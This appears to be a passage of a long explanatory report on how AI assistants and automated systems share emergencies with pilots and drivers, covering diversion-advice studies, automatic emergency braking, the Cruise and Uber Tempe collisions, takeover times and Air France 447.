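The models had no access to the handbooks, so the results probably understate how well an assistant that could search them would perform. Reading the right page should prevent many of the contradictions. It would help less with the skipped steps, since the models had shown in other attempts that they could do them. A human partner might notice a missing step, but that depends on how closely she checks.

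### Recommending an airport, or helping the pilot choose

Choosing where to divert suits a partnership because it usually allows some time and depends on many considerations. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of helping pilots make this choice. In the study, 32 professional airline pilots each flew an Airbus A320 simulator alone through three emergencies.

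The study split the pilots evenly between four versions of a tablet display. All four showed a table of nearby airports, with their weather, runways and distance. One had no other support. Another recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. A third never recommended anything but used colours to point out possible problems at each airport, before and during the emergency. The last used the colours in normal flight and gave recommendations in the emergency. The "AI" was a scoring formula the researchers tuned by hand, so the study examines how pilots respond to advice, not how good machine-learned advice would be.

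The researchers deliberately made the software's recommendation flawed in the third emergency. A power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without taking traffic into account. The pilots of every other flight bound for Hamburg would want to land there too. The table shows how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, and how much faster each group chose an airport in an earlier emergency, an engine failure after leaving Geneva.

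| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after the engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| Airport table only | 1 of 8 | (baseline) |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

The recommendations seem to have stopped pilots from thinking of something that most would otherwise have considered, even though the researchers had told them that the AI ignored anything not shown in the table. The pilots were not in a hurry either, since this was the least urgent of the three emergencies.

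With eight pilots in each group, the difference between 1 and 6 is unlikely to be chance, but the evidence from the other comparisons is much weaker. If adding hints made no difference to pilots who got recommendations, a drop at least as large as the one from 6 to 3 would still occur about one time in six. The hints could also mislead. Some pilots turned towards Hanover because the display marked slightly wet runways in red, even though they considered the runways elsewhere safe. An airliner normally has a second pilot, who might have mentioned the traffic.

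Recommendations don't always have this effect. In the remaining emergency, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. All but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, the nearest airport, regardless of which display they had. The group that had used the hints beforehand and then got a recommendation decided about 80 seconds sooner than the group that got only the recommendation, although the difference was not statistically conclusive. Many in the first group had already picked Casablanca during normal flight, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

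### Automation bias

The pilots who chose Hanover showed automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue without checking it against other evidence. In the best-known demonstration, a simulator experiment published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues showed professional pilots a false engine-fire message while the other engine readings stayed normal. Nearly all the pilots who saw it shut the engine down. Some later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown, which suggests that pilots' later accounts of whether they checked the evidence are a poor test for automation bias.

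Sellen and Horvitz describe another form of the bias, in which people fail to act because the machine has not alerted them. This is closer to what happened in the Hanover case, where the display gave no warning about traffic. They also compare pilots who trust an autopilot too much with junior crew who don't question their captain. A crew could ignore an AI copilot if they treat it as a junior, or be afraid to contradict it if they treat it as an expert.

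Telling pilots to monitor the AI more carefully is unlikely to be enough. Sellen and Horvitz cite a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching for rare events beyond about half an hour. They also worry that people who leave diagnosis to a machine will lose the skill they need to question it. When autopilots were new, some specialists suggested that the computer should monitor the pilot instead.

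### Comparing where the pilot and the machine look

MIT's Air-Guardian is a machine-learned system that partners with the pilot by tracking the pilot's eyes. Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, trained a neural network to fly by imitating two hours of expert flying. The network gets the same view as the pilot and continually computes its own control commands.

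Another algorithm calculates which parts of the view most influenced the network's command, while an eye tracker records where the pilot is looking. Air-Guardian reduces the network's attention to a central point and measures how far the pilot's gaze is from it. The pilot flies unless that distance exceeds a set threshold, in which case the network takes over. The pilot is therefore deferring to the AI whenever their gaze is too far from the network's point of attention, although MIT presents this as a partnership.

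Six people tested Air-Guardian by flying a simulated aircraft through a canyon with a joystick. Each flew 10 rounds with it and 10 without. The collision rate was 46% when they flew alone and 23% with Air-Guardian.

The six participants had no training in the task. Yin and colleagues chose them because the network was no better than a professional pilot, so the result may not extend to airline crews. The simulator results also do not include how often the network collided when it flew alone. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether the partnership helped or the network was just a better pilot than the novices.

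Where a pilot is looking also doesn't reliably show whether she has understood the situation. The captain of Air India 855 relied on an attitude indicator, which is what a pilot should look at when there is no visible horizon, but he wrongly believed what it showed. The crew of Qantas 32 had good reason to spend a long time looking at warning messages instead of the view ahead.

Air-Guardian's defenders could fairly reply that a pilot busy with warning messages needs someone else to fly, as in any human crew, but a human copilot would say "my airplane" first. MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* mentions feedback that a visible indicator, such as a bar, would make it clearer when the system has control. A spoken announcement that the pilot has to acknowledge would be closer to what crews already do, although it wouldn't work with a pilot who can't respond.

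### Startle and rejected advice

A sudden bang or a lightning strike can leave a pilot unable to think clearly for a while. James Blundell, who studies these reactions at Cranfield University, told Communications of the ACM that a human colleague can recognise the state and talk the pilot through it. An AI may not detect that anything is wrong. Researchers are studying whether an AI could detect the state from facial temperature, eye movements and speech, but Blundell says this work is at a very early stage. This problem is one reason the European Union Aviation Safety Agency does not yet consider it safe enough to leave one airline pilot alone at the controls during cruise.

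Human pilots also check their perceptions with each other, for instance by asking whether the other heard a strange noise. An assistant that reads only instruments and manuals can't answer that question or detect a smell in the cabin, even if it has a complete record of the engine's temperature.

Startled or overloaded pilots may reject good advice or fail to take it in. The pilots interviewed about AI in the cockpit were especially worried about systems that help when the workload is low but add to it when it is high. In an emergency, pilots might have to dismiss irrelevant alerts or type in information that a human colleague would already know. After a few such experiences, they may switch the assistant off or ignore it when it is right.

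Checking the advice takes effort too. One pilot in the diversion study warned that a crew who want to make their own decision but also use everything the computer offers could "need ages". This is a particular problem with language models, because a wrong answer may read as well as a right one. Without any checks, a pilot will eventually act on an invented answer, but checking every answer uses up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

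### Which remedies are likely to work?

One remedy is for the AI to explain its recommendations. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier studies of explanations had mixed results, and that explanations often led people, even experts, to trust the AI blindly. In their own study, 17 of the 32 pilots asked what information the system had used, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, but only three wanted to know why it had recommended a particular airport.

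This suggests showing pilots the evidence and what is missing from it. A general statement that the software considers only what is in the table did not stop the pilots from choosing Hanover, but a note beside the recommendation, such as "traffic at Hanover not checked", might have. An assistant that searches the manual could display the original page next to its summary so that the crew can spot an invented step. Skipped steps are harder to spot, but conventional software could compare the actual switch positions with the checklist instead of relying on the language model's report that it has finished.

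The AI could also state how confident it is, as Sellen and Horvitz recommend. Suppose it gives 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and the crew have time to check only 20. If they check 20 at random, they will find about 2 of the errors. If the AI marks 20 as doubtful and 8 of the errors are among them, the crew can find all 8 by checking those instead.

Zhang and colleagues consider showing the AI's confidence more promising than giving explanations, because it has repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on an AI. But it works only if the AI is right about as often as its stated confidence implies, and models can be wrong even when that confidence is high. A blocked airspeed probe could move most of the errors into the 80 recommendations marked as reliable. The crew would then check the wrong ones and might be worse off than if they had seen no confidence ratings.

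Asking for the pilot's view before showing the AI's is one of the best-supported approaches. In studies of other tasks, it reduced overreliance, although people disliked it and got no help while deciding. In the diversion study, three pilots in the recommendations group set the AI's suggestions aside and worked out their own options for the Hamburg closure. Two of them considered the traffic, which nobody else in that group did. One participant compared asking the pilot first to good practice in a human crew, where the copilot will probably just agree if the captain names her preferred airport first.

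The AI should produce its recommendation before it receives the pilot's opinion, or the two won't be independent. The diversion display let pilots edit the criteria behind its recommendations, and some relaxed them until the software recommended the airport they already preferred. They took this as confirmation, even though their own edits had produced the result. One pilot could not get the software to recommend his choice, and this made him reconsider it.

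Asking the Air India captain for his view first would not have helped, because he already had a firm one and was acting on it. Saying it aloud might even have made him more reluctant to drop it. Asking first also takes time. Sellen and Horvitz's advice on sequencing does not resolve this problem, since they say that the timing of AI advice affects people's judgement in complex ways and needs more research.

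Pilots can avoid some of that delay by having a diversion airport in mind before anything goes wrong. The continuous hints encouraged them to do this throughout the flight, and it helped when the passenger fell ill. It helped less after the engine failure, because the aircraft flew on for several minutes while they secured the engine, before they chose an airport. An assistant could update the plan during those minutes and point out what has changed, such as an airport that is no longer within easy reach, before it recommends anything.

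## When should a car act against, or without, its driver?

A car that waits for its driver's agreement can't help him when he is about to hit a pedestrian. Usually he isn't reacting because he hasn't seen the danger, so the car only has to act without him. Occasionally he is making things worse, for example by pressing the accelerator instead of the brake, and then the car would have to act against him. Regulators have been much more willing to let cars act without the driver than against him.

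### How automatic emergency braking works

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or other sensors to detect vehicles and people ahead. In most recent cars, machine-learned software recognises objects in the camera image, while conventional rules decide when to brake. The system brakes if the driver hasn't, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

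The decision depends largely on the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second, so it has two seconds left when it is 28 metres from a stationary car. A typical system might sound a warning at that point, brake gently half a second later, and brake fully with about one second left. When the obstacle is a car ahead, UN rules generally require a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, unless the system could not have foreseen the collision that early.

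Time to collision can be misleading because it assumes that neither speed will change. Two cars travelling 12 metres apart at the same speed are not getting closer, so they seem safe until the one in front brakes. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the US standard, includes a test of this situation at 50 km/h.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 21 metres before he touches the brake, so he hits her at full speed. An automatic system that reacts in 0.2 seconds covers 3 metres. If the brakes then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs another 12 metres to stop, which leaves it 5 metres short of her. The driver would have needed 33 metres to stop.

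If the pedestrian steps out between 15 and 33 metres ahead, only the automatic system can stop in time. An attentive driver might notice her on the kerb and slow down before she steps out, but automatic braking still lets him do that.

### How many crashes does it prevent?

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* combined manufacturers' records of each car's equipment with police crash reports. The data covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, of which about 2.1 million were analysed, according to WardsAuto. Cars with automatic emergency braking rear-ended other vehicles 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction grew from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models,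 according to The Brake Report.

In a newer PARTS study of only those crashes that injured someone, automatic braking cut rear-end crashes by nearly 60% for the 2021–2023 models. This makes sense because braking too late to avoid a crash still makes the impact gentler.

The researchers left for later work whether the systems had activated in these crashes. The warning may have prevented some other crashes by getting the driver to brake. The figures therefore measure the benefit of the whole package, and we can't tell from them how much comes from automatic braking. Carmakers supplied much of the data on their own products, but the effect is so large and has grown so steadily that it would be hard to attribute to bias.

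Pedestrians benefit much less. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports that the systems reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%. Darkness is probably one reason. In AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, Greg Brannon, who directs car research at the American motoring organisation AAA, says most pedestrian deaths happen at night. He calls recent improvements promising but says the systems gave mixed results when the pedestrian wore high-visibility clothing, which roadside workers rely on.

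Track tests show a similar contrast between simple and complicated situations. In AAA's *Safety Progress in New AEB Technology* (2024), new models avoided every forward collision at up to 35 mph (56 km/h), while 2017–2018 models had avoided only 51%. CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns* (2026) describes 74 runs in which AAA tested four 2026 models at a simulated intersection. All four passed a standard left-turn test, but only the Tesla Model Y avoided a vehicle that turned into its path. The Hyundai Tucson did not respond in left turns made without a turn signal, although drivers who forget to signal may be the ones who most need the help. Its software presumably uses the signal to predict where the car is going.

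### Braking for nothing

False activations are most dangerous in heavy lorries. Truckers told US regulators during an earlier consultation that a bridge's shadow or a guardrail on a bend could set off the brakes, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with nothing in the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a truck that jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after a false activation and nearly hit the median.

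Eighteen complaints don't establish a rate of false activations, since many drivers never report them. Complaints also leave out the collisions that the same brakes prevented. But the truckers have a good argument that results from cars may not apply to trucks, because a truck's stopping behaviour changes with its load, and liquid in a tanker keeps moving when the brakes come on.

Cars have had false activations too. In 2021, Tesla recalled more than 11,000 cars after an over-the-air software update that could cause false collision warnings or sudden braking. Tesla fixed the fault with another over-the-air update. Such updates allow quick repairs, but they can also introduce a fault into thousands of cars at once.

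### What the rules require

The US standard, FMVSS 127, sets much stricter braking requirements than UN Regulation 152. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reproduces the UN regulation for adoption in Australia.

| | UN Regulation 152 | US standard (FMVSS 127) |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which the car must brake for a car ahead | 10–60 km/h | 10–145 km/h |
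| Speeds at which it must brake for a pedestrian | 20–60 km/h | 10–73 km/h |
| Top speed at which it must avoid a stationary car in tests, with no braking by the driver | About 40 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Tests with pedestrians in the dark | Not required | Required |
| Driver override | By steering or flooring the accelerator, for example | No requirement |
| Off switch | Allowed | Mostly forbidden |

Under the UN rules, drivers can override the system at any time by a conscious action, though they may have less than a second to do so. The rules treat flooring the accelerator as a deliberate choice, but a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may also floor it. A separate UN regulation, No. 175, covers one version of this mistake, in which the driver floors the accelerator of a stationary car with an obstacle just ahead. The car then limits its acceleration, acting against its driver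 in a situation where hardly anyone could have a good reason to accelerate. Japan plans to require such systems in new cars from 2028.

The US standard doesn't specify whether the driver may override automatic braking by accelerating. In its tests, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning, unless cruise control is on, so the tests don't show what the car does if the driver keeps pressing it. The standard also includes a test for false activation, in which the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. The car may not add 0.25 g or more, about a quarter of full braking, to the driver's own braking.

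NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024 and expected it to save at least 360 lives a year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, challenged it in court in January 2025. Its main complaint is that cars can't realistically avoid the vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. In the tests at the highest speeds, though, the driver also brakes one second after the warning, so the system only has to add the braking the driver doesn't provide. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the government reviewed the standard, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

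On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. Despite that headline, the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule. The agency cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speed and in low light (CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026). Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. They can point to the Tesla Model Y, which has already passed NHTSA tests that include braking for pedestrians (Reuters' *Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance tests*, 2026), although those tests are part of a consumer rating programme separate from the standard.

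New cars would still have automatic braking despite the delay; the dispute is over how well it must work. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 carmakers that made a voluntary promise in 2016 now fit automatic braking to nearly all the light vehicles they sell in the US.

### Why steering is harder than braking

At high speed, swerving can avoid a crash that braking can't. Suppose a car can move two metres sideways, enough to miss an obstacle, in 0.9 seconds. At 50 km/h the swerve takes 12 metres of road, the same as full braking. At 100 km/h the swerve takes 25 metres and braking takes 48.

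This also explains why automatic braking is more contentious at high speed. To stop for a stationary lorry at 100 km/h, the car has to react 54 metres away, but at that point a driver who means to change lanes can still do so safely. The car will therefore sometimes brake when the driver was already in control of the situation. The Alliance warns that the US standard will make cars brake erratically. Its members would save money under a weaker rule, but the stopping distance gives some support to their warning.

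When it is too late to stop, a car would need to be far more certain of the emergency to swerve by itself than to brake, because an unnecessary swerve could do much more harm than unnecessary braking. Braking keeps the car in its own lane and reduces the force of a crash even if it comes too late to prevent one. Before swerving, the system has to establish that the space beside the car is empty and will still be empty a second later. If a motorcycle is coming up fast from behind, or the verge is soft, the swerve may cause a worse crash than the one it prevents. It may also kill someone who was not otherwise in danger.

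When a car steers to avoid a crash, the driver's hands are usually on the wheel too. If he steers right while the car steers left, the car may hit the obstacle. UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, allows emergency steering but requires that the driver be able to overpower it. Many carmakers confine the function further, so that it steers only within the lane or adds force only after the driver has started to swerve. The second design is a partnership lasting about a second, in which the driver chooses the manoeuvre and the car helps him carry it out.

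### When the driver doesn't respond

If a driver faints on a clear motorway, the car has more time to act, because it can keep to its lane for a while as it checks whether he is conscious. Volkswagen's Emergency Assist, for example, first sounds a warning if the driver stops steering. If he still doesn't react, it jolts the brakes to rouse him, then turns on the hazard lights and stops the car. Newer versions can also move to the edge of the road if the traffic allows. Conventional rules determine this sequence, though such systems may use machine-learned software to find lane markings or watch the driver's face.

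These systems act if the driver doesn't respond, as Garmin's Autoland does in aircraft. If the driver is well, he can take the wheel and cancel the stop, so a false alarm does him little harm. At 100 km/h the car travels 280 metres during a ten-second wait for his answer, which is acceptable only because it is steering itself in the meantime. An unconscious driver may slump against the wheel or press the accelerator, and a system that treats this as an override will give control back to someone who can't use it.

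In 2018, the bus maker Hino introduced an emergency stop system that a passenger can start with a button if the driver collapses, so software doesn't have to judge the driver's condition. The original model slowed the coach to a stop without steering, which could leave it in a traffic lane at risk of being hit from behind. Stopping there is still much safer than continuing to move with nobody driving.

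### Toyota's Guardian

Automatic braking acts on one control in one kind of emergency. Toyota's Guardian concept would go further, with a system that could steer, brake or accelerate if a crash is close. Gill Pratt, who led the Toyota Research Institute as it developed Guardian, compared it to the flight-envelope protection in a modern fighter jet. Toyota contrasted Guardian with Chauffeur, its name for a car that drives itself using much the same technology.

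One advantage of Guardian over full automation is that the system doesn't have to handle everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver would crash in 1,000 of every 100,000 dangerous situations, and the automated system in 100. If their failures were independent, both would fail in one situation out of the 100,000. In practice they would fail together more often, for instance in fog, but the combination could still be much safer than either alone.

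Wrong interventions could remove most of that benefit. If Guardian turned 50 harmless moments into crashes over the same period, the total would be 51, about half of what the fully automated car would cause in this example. That total would depend almost entirely on how often Guardian intervened wrongly. No carmaker is known to have sold a full Guardian system, so there are no real figures from road use.

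Drivers would also change their behaviour. A driver whom Guardian has rescued three times while he was texting may text more. Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) gives a reason to expect lapses even from people who drive for themselves. Missy Cummings, a former navy fighter pilot who studies automation at George Mason University, measured people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving and found that it dropped after about 20 minutes on average. Such lapses support having a Guardian, but they also mean the driver may be a weaker partner than the calculation assumes.

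Cummings considers automatic braking and blind-spot warnings essential but distrusts convenience features that drive for the person. In about 200 runs, her team drove several recent models towards an inflatable dummy at 40 mph with their hands-free systems on, and found that one system could not reliably detect it. With Guardian, the driver would at least be watching the road when the system failed to detect someone.

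### When stopping is the wrong thing to do

A car without a driver has nobody to send a takeover request to, so it needs its own minimal risk manoeuvre, which is usually to pull over and stop. That is sensible after most faults, but a collision in San Francisco showed that it can go badly wrong.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

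Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. The car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and Cruise had designed the car to move out of traffic after side impacts. The woman's legs were in view of one camera throughout, but the machine-learned perception software did not keep track of her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

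Later that month, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so they would stay put after a similar collision. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

The machine-learned perception failed, but the pull-over rule turned that failure into a second injury. Cruise's engineers had assumed that the main danger after a crash was other traffic. That is often true, and a car that stays in its lane after every minor bump will cause some further crashes. But when a car has hit something it can't identify, moving could kill a person, while waiting mostly holds up traffic. It would be safer for the car to stay where it is after any impact unless it can establish that nobody is beneath or beside it.

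Staying still can also be the wrong action. In 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in its crews' way, for example by stopping in front of a fire engine. Stopping on a level crossing is even more dangerous.

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped in the streets. Cummings says they put the city in gridlock because they were waiting to hear from their remote operators. Waymo said its cars normally treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from staff, and that the power cut had produced a surge of requests. Each car stopped as a precaution, but together they blocked roads that emergency crews might have needed. Waymo reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have, but crash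 figures would not include harm to a patient whose ambulance arrived late.

### What can remote staff do?

Huang and colleagues distinguish remote driving, in which a person elsewhere controls the vehicle directly, from remote assistance, in which the vehicle drives itself and the person gives higher-level guidance, such as confirming a decision. Waymo describes its arrangement as assistance.

In either case, the remote worker needs time to understand the scene, as Huang and colleagues point out. A car at 50 km/h travels 140 metres while someone spends ten seconds connecting and looking around. Remote staff therefore can't prevent an imminent collision, and a poor mobile connection would slow them further. A rule that NHTSA proposed in June 2026 reflects this. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, on-board systems would have to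 control a driverless car's brakes, and a manufacturer could not rely only on commands sent from outside.

Remote staff are more useful once the car has stopped. They can look through its cameras, speak to passengers, call an ambulance and decide whether the car should move again. In the Cruise collision, the car dragged the woman for only a few seconds, so nobody could have intervened in time. But if the car had been built to wait for a person's approval before moving again, someone would have had time to check the cameras and might have seen her legs.

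This works only if enough people are available. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Seven people could just about keep up. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 80 people. Because one event can trigger all these requests at once, a company that hires for the average day will be short of staff in a citywide emergency. It could keep more people on call, or let the cars handle dead traffic lights without asking, but that would give the cars more authority when the roads are most confusing.

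Police officers or firefighters at the scene can sometimes help sooner by getting into a Waymo car and driving it out of the way, since it still has a steering wheel and pedals. NHTSA's proposal would let manufacturers leave the brake pedal out of cars designed without manual controls, partly because a passenger might press it at the wrong moment. If one of those cars stopped across the entrance to a fire station, the crew couldn't get in and drive it away.

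## What happens when the machine hands the emergency back?

A driverless car has to cope with an emergency alone, but most automation relies on a person as backup. An autopilot or a driving feature does the routine work, and the human takes over when it fails or meets conditions it can't handle. The human therefore gets the hardest part of the job at short notice, after a long time with little to do.

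Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and on flight decks in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", and Sellen and Horvitz apply the paper to modern AI. Operators get out of practice at the skills they need when the automation fails. They also take over without having seen how the trouble developed, because they were attending to something else.

### Why people stop watching

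People could make up for this by watching closely, but their attention fades when they have nothing to do. A driver who is steering gets constant feedback, because the car drifts when he looks away. If the car steers itself, he can look at his phone for ten seconds and nothing happens, so he comes to believe that looking away is safe. Sellen and Horvitz cite studies in which even adaptive cruise control, which handles only the car's speed, made drivers slower to respond to hazards. They also cite research linking jobs that consist mostly of monitoring to stress and poor health, so demanding more vigilance can harm the people doing it even where it works.

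Better automation can make the human a worse backup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers using an automated feature have to take over 100 times in a million kilometres and fail to do so 5% of the time, causing 5 crashes. Engineers then make the feature ten times as reliable, so drivers have to take over only 10 times. Someone who drives 40 kilometres a day would now go nearly seven years between takeovers. If drivers have stopped paying attention by then and fail 60% of the time, there will be 6 crashes. Nobody knows whether real drivers get worse that quickly, and in many cases the more reliable feature will still be safer overall. But its makers can't assume that drivers will stay as alert as they were with the old one.

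### How long does a takeover take?

A driver who gets a takeover request has to notice it, look at the road, understand what is happening, decide what to do and act. Some of these steps overlap, since he can move his hands to the wheel while still looking around. Researchers usually measure the time from the request, or from when the hazard appears, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button.

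*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover time measurements. It includes 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The overall average was 2.7 seconds. The longest average, 19.8 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

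Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.3 seconds longer to take over, on average. A visual task that left their hands free added only 0.3 seconds. In the few studies that compared types of alert, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request. Age made no consistent difference, but people were a full second faster on their second takeover in an experiment. A driver on a real road may get his first takeover request in his first emergency, so averages that include practised participants probably underestimate how long he would take.

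*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found a much wider range in an experiment without any emergency. The 26 participants travelled at a simulated 70 mph, and their takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Drivers with another task to do were slower, and their times varied more.

At motorway speed, a car needs roughly another 58 metres to stop if the driver brakes hard at the end of an average takeover.

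| Takeover | Time | Distance covered at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest average in Zhang and colleagues' collection | 0.7 seconds | 21 metres |
| Overall average | 2.7 seconds | 83 metres |
| Slowest average | 19.8 seconds | 605 metres |
| Slowest individual in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 25.7 seconds | 785 metres |

Slow drivers matter more for safety than the average driver. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) notes that individuals could have been much slower than the averages in the collection, and *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) urges designers to consider the whole range of takeover times. Suppose drivers take 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and the long tail of slow responses usual for reaction times. About 1 driver in 50 would then need more than 7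 seconds, and about 1 in 370 would need more than 10.

A longer deadline also makes people slower to take over. In studies that compared deadlines, drivers with more time took over 1.35 seconds later on average, presumably because they used some of it to look around. The delay can be worthwhile. Liang's 2025 systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, associates longer deadlines with later but better takeovers. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier reviews that considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds adequate. However, their own analysis measured only how soon people acted, not how well, so a takeover it counted as fast could still have caused a crash.

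### Air France 447

The crew of Air France Flight 447 took control almost immediately but never understood what was wrong. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Shortly after 2:10, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings fell and no longer matched. In response, the plane's conventional automation disconnected the autopilot and then the automatic thrust, and dropped the hard limits that normally prevent a stall.

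The copilot on the right immediately said that he had the controls. Measured by takeover time, the usual standard, he did extremely well, but he also pulled the nose up, and the aircraft was soon climbing at about 6,000 feet a minute. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague correctly said that they had lost the speeds. Neither copilot called for the procedure for this, which was based on holding suitable pitch and thrust.

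The aircraft lost speed as it climbed. After 46 seconds the stall warning came on, and it sounded for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but the copilot who was flying kept pulling up. He may have thought they were flying too fast, because he had been wrongly trained to associate the shaking that comes before a stall with excessive speed too. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

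The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Around then the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was deeply stalled. The computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and could not trigger the warning without valid ones. Pushing the nose down was the right response, but when the copilot did so, the readings became valid and the warning started again. It stopped when he made the mistake of pulling up. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing everyone on board.

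The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the cockpit displays never showed this. They showed a rapid series of messages about the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and one copilot lost time reading them out. The copilots had practised for unreliable speed readings in a simulator, but not at high altitude, and they had known beforehand what was coming.

Investigators found that other crews who got brief stall warnings after losing their speed readings had also tended to think them false, which suggests that the two pilots were not unusually poor. In those earlier incidents, the aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths, so Airbus, Air France and the authorities had considered the procedure a sufficient safeguard. They were relying on crews to diagnose the failure, even though crews had repeatedly not used it.

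### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system. Such systems generally use machine-learned software to recognise objects, but the rules that mattered most here, about when the car could brake, were conventionally programmed. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in emergencies.

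The car was travelling at about 70 km/h. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the car's software classified Herzberg in the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it placed her | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path | Continued |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, outside its path | Continued |
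| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Standing still or driving along the next lane | Continued |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in its lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In its path | Held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In its path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gently |

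The car's sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software couldn't predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so they programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in an emergency while the software checked the hazard or the operator took control. The car gave her no alert during that second. Afterwards, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking.

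The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. If it had braked at the system's maximum as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 28 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes need to build up force. But Uber had limited how abruptly the braking could increase, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been about 56 km/h. To hit her at a much lower speed, the car would have had to start braking much earlier or been allowed to brake much more aggressively.

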